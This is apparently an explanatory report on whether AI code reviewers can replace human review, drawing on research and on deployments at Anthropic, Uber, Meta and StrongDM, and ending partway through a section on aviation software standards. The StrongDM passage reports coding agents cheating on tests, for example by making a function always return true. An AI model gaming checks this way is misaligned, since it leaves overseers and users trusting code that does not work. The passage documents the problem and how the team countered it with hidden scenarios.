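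Some teams keep architecture decision records, short documents that explain a design choice and the reasons for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models could tell if projects' code followed such decisions. On 305 decisions that people checked, the best model was right 91% of the time, and it identified 88% of the decisions that the code did not follow. The people saw the models' answers before judging the code, which may have made them more likely to agree. The most common mistakes concerned how the software was deployed, which the code often doesn't show. Larger models would probably do better, but they would still need to be given that information.

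Most design decisions are never formally recorded. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to extract design rules from old review discussions, then had people check which rules applied to which tasks. Three models voted on whether agents' changes followed the rules, and their verdicts matched those of human experts 81% of the time. Fewer than half of the changes that passed the tests followed all the relevant rules. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules, so better test results wouldn't necessarily mean better design.

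One task came from Django, a web framework. Developers had once fixed a problem with duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests, but they withdrew it because it failed with PostgreSQL, a database. Almost ten years later, reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose a different fix. An agent given the same problem also used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

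Giving agents the relevant rules in advance reduced violations by at most about 6 percentage points, and more than 30% of the rules' checks still found a violation. A team therefore has to check the code against its design rules after the agent writes it, even if the instructions included those rules. The rules came from reviewers who noticed problems in earlier changes, so a team that stopped reviewing design would have fewer new rules for the models to enforce.

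### Is a single change the right place to review design?

Monperrus replies that reviewing individual changes was never a good way to protect architecture, because reviewers mostly comment on surface problems. He argues that teams should rely on design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews, and reserve human attention for novel architectural choices.

The OpenStack figures partly support this, since very few comments were about erosion. A separate review can also consider how the whole system fits together. But developers fixed most of the design problems that reviewers raised, some of which would otherwise have reached the shared code. The second refund routine is also unlikely to count as a novel architectural choice. It would look like part of an ordinary new feature, so nobody would send it to an architect.

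Written records have weaknesses too. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research showing that architecture documents in open-source projects are informal, rarely up to date and often written by one person. Monperrus's alternative could work for a team that keeps good records, turns the important ones into tests and regularly checks the whole codebase for duplicated functions. A team that stops reviewing changes without taking these steps would lose some protection.

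A more radical reply is that design will matter less because future agents will repair poor structure with little effort. Pan and colleagues' results give this some support, and the models in all these experiments are older than today's best. An agent could probably merge the shop's two refund routines in minutes once someone asked it to.

The hard part may be deciding what the merged routine should do. Suppose that after a year one routine refunds the delivery charge and the other doesn't. Both pass their tests, and customers have received different refunds depending on which page they used. An agent can rewrite the code either way, but someone at the shop has to decide which policy is right and whether to pay the customers who got less.

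## Can AI reviewers cover what the other checks miss?

An AI reviewer might notice that the shop has two card-refund routines and that nothing checks who owns an order. If AI reviewers found such faults reliably, teams would have much less reason to read every line.

### From diff to comments

According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its AI reviewer, opening a pull request starts a group of agents that examine the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. Another step checks every suspected problem against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

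*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes Uber's in-house AI reviewer. The system skips configuration files and generated code, and gives the model the changed lines and nearby functions and definitions. Separate assistants look for bugs, breaches of Uber's coding rules and security vulnerabilities. A second model then scores each comment, and the system drops comments that score low or fall in categories that developers have tended to dislike.

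The problems an AI reviewer can find depend on what it can read. In the refund code, the mixed-up numbers and the unsafe query are visible in the diff. The reviewer needs the task description to see that `days < 30` is wrong, and it has to search the rest of the codebase to recognise the second refund routine. It can't discover that the 30-day window should be 14 days unless the right figure is somewhere it can read.

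A type checker gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but an AI reviewer may report a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, which doesn't match Uber's experience. Uber runs its reviewer five times on the final code to check whether a developer has fixed a problem, because a single run might miss a problem that is still there.

A change with no comments from an AI reviewer may not have been reviewed at all. Anthropic's reviewer posts a neutral result that never blocks a merge, even when the review crashes or times out. A team that wants the review to block merges has to write its own rule, which should check the number of serious findings and confirm that the review finished.

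### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus considers four goals of review: finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. AI agents could look for defects by reading whole files, tests and each function's history, whereas a person mostly reads the diff. They could also enforce naming and documentation rules that linters can't express, and explain each change to the team.

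He also argues that it makes little sense to have agents write code and people review it. Agents produce so much plausible code that reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents improve, reviewers spend the same number of hours, but there are fewer bugs that only a person would catch. In his view, human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth.

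He answers several objections:

- AI reviewers may miss defects and approve a change without expressing any doubt. Monperrus would have several agents, possibly built on different models, agree before a change can merge, and would train them to report when they are unsure.
- A model may overlook the same vulnerabilities that it tends to write. He would give security approval to models that specialise in it.
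- Reviewers protect a system's architecture. He would leave that to design documents and separate architecture reviews.
- Somebody has to answer for harm. He would deal with ethical questions when setting requirements and monitoring the released product, and keep a named person for code where the law requires one.

Besides that regulated code, he would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The last exception is hard to apply because people may not notice that a requirement is missing. The refund change belongs there, since the agent never received the 14-day policy, but nobody at the shop knew about the omission when the agent started work.

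Monperrus presents no new experiment. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which measures how well agents fix bugs rather than how well they find them in someone else's change. It also counts some fixes as successful that maintainers would reject. Results from companies that use AI reviewers and from tests on code with known bugs are more relevant.

### What Anthropic and Uber report

Anthropic runs its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of wrong findings may be higher, since engineers can ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system.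 The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem. At Anthropic, a person still decides whether to approve each pull request.

Uber's AI reviewer used models from 2025. Developers rated 75% of its comments useful. They addressed about 65% of its comments, compared with 51% of comments from human reviewers. Part of that gap arises because the system filters out comments about readability and style, which developers disliked getting from AI, and concentrates on bugs and similar problems. Human reviewers comment mostly on maintainability, so the two percentages describe different kinds of comment.

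Neither company's acceptance figures show how many faults the reviewer missed. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults. One reviewer posts ten comments, nine of them correct, and another posts 100 comments, 60 of them correct. Developers would accept 90% of the first reviewer's comments and 60% of the second's, even though the first missed 91 faults and the second missed 40. Filtering out low-scoring comments, as Uber does, raises the acceptance rate but can also remove correct comments.

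*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The tool's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective test on claude.ai, the website for its chatbot. If an AI reviewer had checked each change, it would have found about one in three of the bugs that led to incidents there. All of these bugs had escaped whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, though roughly two-thirds would still have reached users.

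A later incident suggests that context and the choice of model both matter. In March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear a coding agent's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later step, which made the agent forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that the bug got past several human and automated reviews, as well as unit and end-to-end tests. When Anthropic later gave its AI reviewer all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

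### How many known bugs do they find?

In 2026, several groups tested AI reviewers on code changes with known problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses problems that human reviewers had raised. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares five models on 150 code samples. Pereira and colleagues traced bugs in SWE-bench back to the pull requests that introduced them.

The largest of these tests comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and gave each agent the pull request containing the bug, along with the rest of the repository. The agents did not know there was a bug to find. A bug counted as found if it was among the agent's five most important comments.

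| Test | AI reviewer | Share of known problems found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Claude Code, Codex and two others | About 40% |
| *Bigger Isn't Always Better* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | About 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 72% |

Yang and colleagues' rates are higher partly because their test used easier bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and developers discovered the rest later. GPT-5 mini found 33% of the bugs discovered later, almost the same rate as in Pereira and colleagues' test. Newer models account for most of the remaining difference. The rise from 48% to 72% took five months, and companies have since released stronger models, so today's best rates are probably higher.

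Precision is harder to establish. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Claude Haiku 4.5's precision was 49%, so about half its findings were wrong. Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision, because a comment about something other than the known bug could still be correct. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, which a person or another tool would have to sort through.

Claude Opus 5's overall rate combines its 80% detection rate for bugs that human reviewers had caught with its 64% rate for bugs they had missed. If these rates held elsewhere, a team that replaced its reviewers with Claude Opus 5 would miss a fifth of the bugs they used to catch, but fewer bugs would get through in total as long as the reviewers had been catching less than about 76% of them. Trained readers at NASA thought they had found only about half the faults in small programs, so the AI reviewer would probably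 find more bugs in total than human reviewers.

That is good evidence for Monperrus's view of defect detection, at least on open-source code. It doesn't show that the AI reviewer finds everything a person would. The two together caught 82% of the bugs in this sample. Human reviewers were also much better at identifying maintainability problems after the researchers adjusted for other differences, though worse at identifying severe bugs.

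Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system or running the code. Across the open-source tests, agents opened the file containing the bug 96% of the time but correctly identified the bug only 56% of the time. They ran code in just 8% of their steps. Text in a change can also mislead an AI reviewer. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

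Yang and colleagues conclude that agents could handle review on their own only for narrow, low-consequence changes. Meta's automated review system, RADAR, uses an AI reviewer as just one of its layers.

### AI reviewers and security scanners

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compares language models with rule-based scanners on 26 small Python applications containing 676 known vulnerabilities and 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look dangerous. Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, which makes the top-ranked scanner, but they published their data and scoring code.

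| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% |
| Semgrep | 21% | 18% |
| SonarQube | 61% | 7% |

The winner depends on how much a missed vulnerability matters compared with a false alarm. Pellew and Raza ranked the scanners by a score called F3, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall:

```
F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)
```

This formula gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and under it Kolega.Dev scores 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.52. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads 0.61 to 0.52. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, beats Semgrep by a wide margin under either weighting, and its result doesn't depend on the researchers' commercial interest in Kolega.Dev. Language models did especially well on flaws like the one in the refund search, finding 95% of unsafe database queries compared with 32%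 for the rule-based tools.

These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary code. The applications are deliberately vulnerable, made for teaching and competitions, and contain about one vulnerability in every 30 lines. Precision would be lower where vulnerabilities are rarer. The applications were also public, so the models may have seen them, or descriptions of their flaws, in training.

### Do different models miss the same faults?

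Monperrus's remedy for missed defects is to add more AI reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they have identical blind spots, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, for a miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between the two reviewers' misses:

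```
share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 - p)
```

Two studies measured this correlation in language models that judged answers instead of code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models' errors, at which the two code reviewers would both miss about 17% of faults. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, at which both reviewers would miss about 13% of faults.

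The correlation also limits how much a larger panel can add. A panel of *k* judges with a correlation of *r* is roughly equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company make more similar errors. But more accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a 1986 experiment found that programs written separately by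 different people also failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The evidence from code review is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 57%, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

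Yang and colleagues found no benefit from combining different models. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, while combining reviews by three different models found 67%. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to be more comprehensive raised its rate from 66% to 71% without costing more. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports that combining two models worsened the overall score, because they mostly found the same bugs and the second model added its own false alarms. All five models missed the problems in 19 of the 150 samples.

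A weaker reviewer can even do harm if it is allowed to change the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had models review solutions to 116 programming problems without running them, and rewrite any they thought were wrong:

| Author | Correct before review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 91% | 83% |
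| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 90% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions and broke 13. A team can limit this kind of damage by rerunning the tests after each correction, which the experiment did not allow.

A strong AI reviewer from another company still needs something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a specification, a second model is still checking code against code. Even if they had the shop's written task, a panel of reviewers would approve the 30-day window, and their agreement could make the shop more confident in the wrong figure.

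## What happened where changes were merged without human review?

Meta's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) has merged more than 330,000 changes without requiring a person to read them first. Its record can show what happens when a company stops asking people to review some of its changes, which tests on known bugs can't.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. Changes people merged also roughly doubled in length, and the share that got a review within 24 hours fell.

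### How RADAR chooses changes

A change goes through up to five stages, and one that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer:

1. **Author and source.** RADAR separates people's changes from those made by automated tools. The tools include programs that rewrite code by fixed rules, similar programs that use a language model, and Meta's coding agent, RACER. RACER follows runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.
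2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial controls and anything that needs extra reviewers. People must have a suitable role and belong to a team rota for handling failures. A runbook needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no incidents, few rejections by reviewers and few reverts (merged changes that developers later undid).
3. **Risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, which is a failure in the live service. Meta built it by giving its Llama language model further training for this purpose. RADAR compares the score with those of other changes, so a limit of 20% admits only the safest fifth.
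4. **AI review.** Another language model reads the change. It looks for safe types of edit, such as adding tests or log messages, and for risks, such as logic errors and security holes. To approve the change, it must find no risks and have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Final validation.** A last set of fixed checks has to succeed before the merge. Adams and colleagues give few details of these, though they do require acceptable continuous-integration results for people's changes.

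The route depends on where the change came from:

| Source | Usual risk limit | AI review of each change | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | None | No | Approve the program in advance |
| Program using a language model | Safest 20% | Yes | Can reject the change during a delay before the merge |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes | Can reject the change during a delay before the merge |
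| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | The author decides whether to merge, and a colleague may review it later |

The first route is the least controversial. If a program renames a function in 5,000 files by a fixed rule, people can check the rule once instead of reading 5,000 nearly identical edits. An agent's output varies from one change to the next, so RADAR checks each change separately.

A change written by a person can pass at two levels. At the first, called verification, the author can merge immediately and a colleague reviews the code afterwards. At the second, RADAR applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no review. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

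Each RACER runbook also has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that the agent can't alter the testing system without human oversight. Two runbooks that make identical edits can get different treatment if developers have had to undo earlier changes from one of them.

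These rules vary within the company because parts of it can set their own limits. One part effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues say in one place that the AI reviewer requires every edit to belong to a safe category, but in another that it can approve edits that alter what the program does if it judges them correct and low-risk.

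The online shop's refund change would probably go to a human reviewer under either standard, because it adds a feature that pays out money. RADAR's results therefore apply mostly to routine work such as tidying code, and much less to merging a new feature without human review.

### What Meta reports

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues don't break down the total by route, so it is unclear how many of the merged changes came from agents.

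The two rates are also lower than they would be if Meta had counted only merged changes. A change can't cause an incident or need reverting unless it merges, but Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes that RADAR reviewed. Some of the 203,570 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge may have merged later with a person's approval, and others may never have merged. If none of them merged, which is the worst case for RADAR, its rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. Its revert rate would then be just over half that of other changes, and its incident rate would still be only about one thirty-first of theirs.

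RADAR's changes caused some incidents. According to a footnote, experts examined all of them and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts thought a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults, but the literal meaning is only that no reviewer caught them, which is true of almost any fault that reaches users. Even if the experts did think so, they were judging in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or describe them.

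Meta also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". That is impossible, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The actual reduction is about 77% if the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if it means they took 3.3 times as long. The paper gives a more plausible 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review.

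Meta relaxed a risk limit so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making it less safe. They report a 60% approval rate after Meta relaxed the limit but no rate from before. Their revert and incident rates cover all 535,290 changes, so readers can't check whether either rate rose afterward.

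A limit based on ranking doesn't keep risk constant either. If agents' changes became riskier in general and Meta kept updating the ranking, the safest half would become riskier too.

### Low-risk changes cause fewer incidents anyway

RADAR's low incident rate doesn't show that human review was unnecessary, because Meta deliberately gave RADAR the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk score can separate changes: it might flag 10% of them and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 100,000 changes, of which 100 cause an incident:

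| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

The flagged changes have 13.5 times the incident rate of the unflagged ones. That gap comes from sorting alone and would exist even if every change received the same review.

Comparing the incident rates of flagged and unflagged changes could also hide harm from dropping review. Suppose that merging the unflagged changes unread doubled their incidents from 40 to 80. The flagged changes would still have an incident rate almost seven times as high, even though dropping review had caused 40 extra incidents.

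The example explains only part of Meta's fiftyfold gap. Meta compared RADAR's changes with all others, which include some low-risk ones, so sorting by this score alone would produce a smaller difference than 13.5. But RADAR also selects changes by using stricter limits for many sources, requiring a clean record from runbooks and rejecting anything the AI reviewer flags as suspicious. Without knowing how risky the selected changes were to begin with, nobody can work out how much of the gap is due to selection.

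Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also note that removing easy changes from the queue may affect how people review the rest. Reviewers with fewer trivial changes to read might review the risky ones better, a benefit that RADAR's own incident rate wouldn't measure.

Incidents and reverts also don't cover everything review is for. A duplicate refund routine might cause neither for years. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis in which the effect on shared knowledge was acceptable so far, but they give no figures and warn that this may change as RADAR handles more code changes.

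The evidence from Meta's earlier use of the risk score has the same limitation. Meta used to ban most code changes during sensitive periods such as holiday shopping. In 2024, it used the score to let more than 10,000 changes merge during a major partner event, and it reports minimal effect on its live services. This suggests that the score can identify fairly safe changes, but it doesn't show that those changes would have been as safe without human review.

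### A trial that would measure review's contribution

Meta could measure what human review adds by randomly splitting changes that RADAR has approved, all within one narrow band of risk, into two groups. Changes in one group would merge immediately, while those in the other would first go to a colleague, who could ask for corrections or reject them. Researchers would then compare incidents, reverts and later bug fixes over several months. They would have to count every change in its original group, including any that reviewers rejected, because preventing bad merges is part of what review does.

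Such a trial would need to be large because incidents are rare. At the 0.044% rate in the example above, each group would need about 53,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of incidents. RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within weeks, though people would have to read 53,000 changes that the company considers safe. Detecting a 20% increase would take almost a million changes in each group. A smaller company could not rely on incidents alone and would have to measure more common outcomes, such as bug fixes.

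Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a related trial at Meta in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. They randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups. One group had the usual review. For the other, the system assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk, though they could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

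In relative terms, the extra step led to 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by almost 10%. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%.

However, both groups had human review, so the trial compared more review with less and did not test merging without any. It also combined a new reviewer with a warning, and its main measure of safety was the model's risk score, not actual incidents. Code authors had a reason to lower that score because doing so let them avoid the extra approval. Some may have made the code safer, and others may have made edits that mainly affected the score.

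A second trial, with 5,372 high-risk changes, tested a better way of choosing the additional reviewer. Reviewers spent about 11% more time on the changes, and the chosen reviewer made about 10% more comments. But there was no statistically significant difference in how many changes ended up below the high-risk limit or how many their authors abandoned. The trial lasted only two weeks, so it could have missed a small benefit.

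### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM goes much further than Meta. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, describes a three-person team, started in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People describe what the software should do, and agents write and revise the code until it meets the team's standard.

The team soon found that agents cheated on ordinary tests, for example by making a function return `true` whatever its input. It therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code could not see them.

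A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This suits software that contains AI, because such software may behave differently each time, so a single pass or fail means less. But an average can hide a serious fault. If 990 of 1,000 runs were satisfactory, the score would be 99% whether the other ten showed an awkwardly worded message or gave someone access to another person's files.

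StrongDM's software also has to work with outside services. Testing against the real ones is slow and sometimes risky, so agents built replicas of six, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

A replica is useful only if it behaves like the original. If an agent misread Okta's documentation when building both the replica and the product, the two could work together but the product could fail with the real Okta. StrongDM has a partial safeguard against this. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) quotes a team member who says they required the replicas to work with widely used, publicly available client libraries, which programs use to connect to the real services. Those libraries don't depend on the agent's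 understanding, although they may not exercise every unusual case.

Willison saw the system in October 2025 and was impressed by the replicas. He compares the hidden scenarios to having an outside team test the product aggressively, which is expensive but effective. He was also surprised that StrongDM chose to build software that manages users' permissions across several services, because security software is the last thing he would expect a company to build from unreviewed AI code.

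His surprise seems justified, because scenarios can miss the same kinds of errors as other tests. In the online shop, satisfaction could reach 100% even if the code lacked the ownership check, unless a scenario had someone request a refund on another person's order.

Willison also has doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. A fair comparison would include the cost of the human review it replaces, though for an online shop with a few developers, that review would probably be cheaper.

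McCarthy's account contains no figures for defects, security flaws or incidents. It shows that a small team can develop software without reading the code, but not how often that software fails. StrongDM has published about 32,000 lines of one product, a store for AI conversation histories, so outsiders can inspect some of the team's code.

### How much Google leaves to agents

Google produces a great deal of code with AI but still involves people. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code and that developers then review it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports, citing Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that about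 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

The 88% figure measures how much help agents need with the work, not whether anyone checks the result, so it doesn't show that the other 12% merged unread. A developer might still review a change that an agent completed without help, and someone can steer an agent through a long task without reading the code it produces.

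### Failures with and without human review

Nobody read the code line by line on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied. An experienced reviewer might have noticed that the monitors never checked for a usable backup, but the operator could also have found the problem without reading any code, by trying to restore a backup.

By contrast, people had reviewed the change that made Anthropic's coding agent forgetful in March 2026. Requiring human review did not keep the bug from reaching users, whether an agent or a person wrote the change.

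Neither case shows how much review lowers the risk, because we can't tell from one failure how many similar changes caused no trouble. A company could start to measure this by recording, for every merged change, whether an agent wrote it, how risky it looked beforehand and whether a person read it. It could then compare the incident rates of read and unread changes with similar risk scores. That would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since people may choose to read the changes that worry them most, but more informative than comparing RADAR's changes with everything else.

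## What do safety standards and audit rules require?

Meta could decide for itself which changes to merge without anyone reading them, but a company that writes flight-control software has to satisfy a regulator. The aviation industry published its first guidance on such software in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, covers when one person must check another's work and when a tool's result can replace a human check. According to *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the guidance consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence required.

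### Who has to check aircraft software

A separate safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The counts and coverage rules below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code that tests must cover |
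|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | As for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | As for C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No structural requirement, but tests must cover every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

"With independence" means that whoever verifies an item did not develop it. Other published summaries count three fewer objectives with independence at each of levels A to D (30, 18, 5 and 2). In both counts, level B has 13 more than level C, which matches the list in *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard.

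One of those 13 objectives is to show that the source code does what its detailed requirements say. Someone other than the programmer has to show this at level B, but the programmer can do it at level C, where a failure could still significantly reduce the aircraft's safety margin. Aviation therefore doesn't require a second person to check all safety-related code. DO-178C's definition of independence also allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's check.

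The standard distinguishes a review, which gives a qualitative judgement of correctness, from an analysis, which gives repeatable evidence. For example, reading the refund code to see whether it follows the task is a review, while calculating the most memory a program can use is an analysis. An AI reviewer's comments are closer to a review under these definitions, because they can differ from one run to the next.

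### Modified condition/decision coverage

Level A's extra coverage rule applies to decisions with several conditions. Suppose the online shop also accepted late refund requests for faulty goods. Let *A* mean that the customer owns the order, *B* that the request is within the refund window, and *C* that the item is faulty. The shop should pay if `A and (B or C)` is true.

Covering every outcome of this decision takes only two tests, one that pays and one that refuses. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself. For each condition, the tester needs two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. Four tests are enough:

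| Test | A: owns the order | B: within the window | C: faulty | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate *A*, tests 1 and 3 isolate *B*, and tests 3 and 4 isolate *C*. Testing every combination would take eight tests, and each added condition doubles that number. NASA recommends MC/DC when testing them all is impractical.

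Tests 1 and 2 alone would cover both outcomes, but they would also pass if the code ignored faulty goods. Test 4 catches that mistake. Together, the four tests meet the strictest coverage rule for aircraft software, but they would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "*B* or *C*, but not both". That code would refuse a customer who returned a faulty item on time.

MC/DC can't reveal a missing ownership check either. Without the check, the decision is `B or C`, and three tests cover it fully. DO-178C addresses this by requiring tests for every written requirement at levels A through D. If the requirements said that only the owner could get a refund, a tester would have to request a refund on someone else's order. Testers then look for code that these tests never run, which an agent may have added without being asked.

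### What DO-178C takes for granted

All this depends on the requirements being right. Holloway and Graydon point out that following the standard may just produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. The shop's 30-day refund window would go undetected in the same way.

Aviation has a separate process for assessing the safety of the whole system, and software developers must report to it any requirements they add themselves. An online shop rarely has anything similar. Holloway and Graydon warn that adopting DO-178C alone would not work well for fields where developers write their own requirements.

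DO-178C is also weak evidence about how many faults each check catches. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard rarely explains why a set of objectives is sufficient. Experts on the committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed. They agreed less about the reasons, and less still about why each objective applied at a particular level. The standard therefore records what experienced engineers and regulators will accept rather than measured detection rates.

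### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough to do part of the work. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A compiler normally needs no qualification, even though it produces the code that runs on the aircraft, because the team tests the resulting program.

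If a tool does need qualification, the level depends on the damage it could do and on the level of the aircraft software. Rapita Systems gives the combinations, where TQL-1 is the most demanding tool qualification level:

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the team also uses its result to drop or reduce some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
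| Criterion 3: miss an error in the thing it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, lists the evidence. TQL-5 has 14 objectives and TQL-1 has 76. These are the main additions at each level, based on Holloway and Graydon's analysis:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
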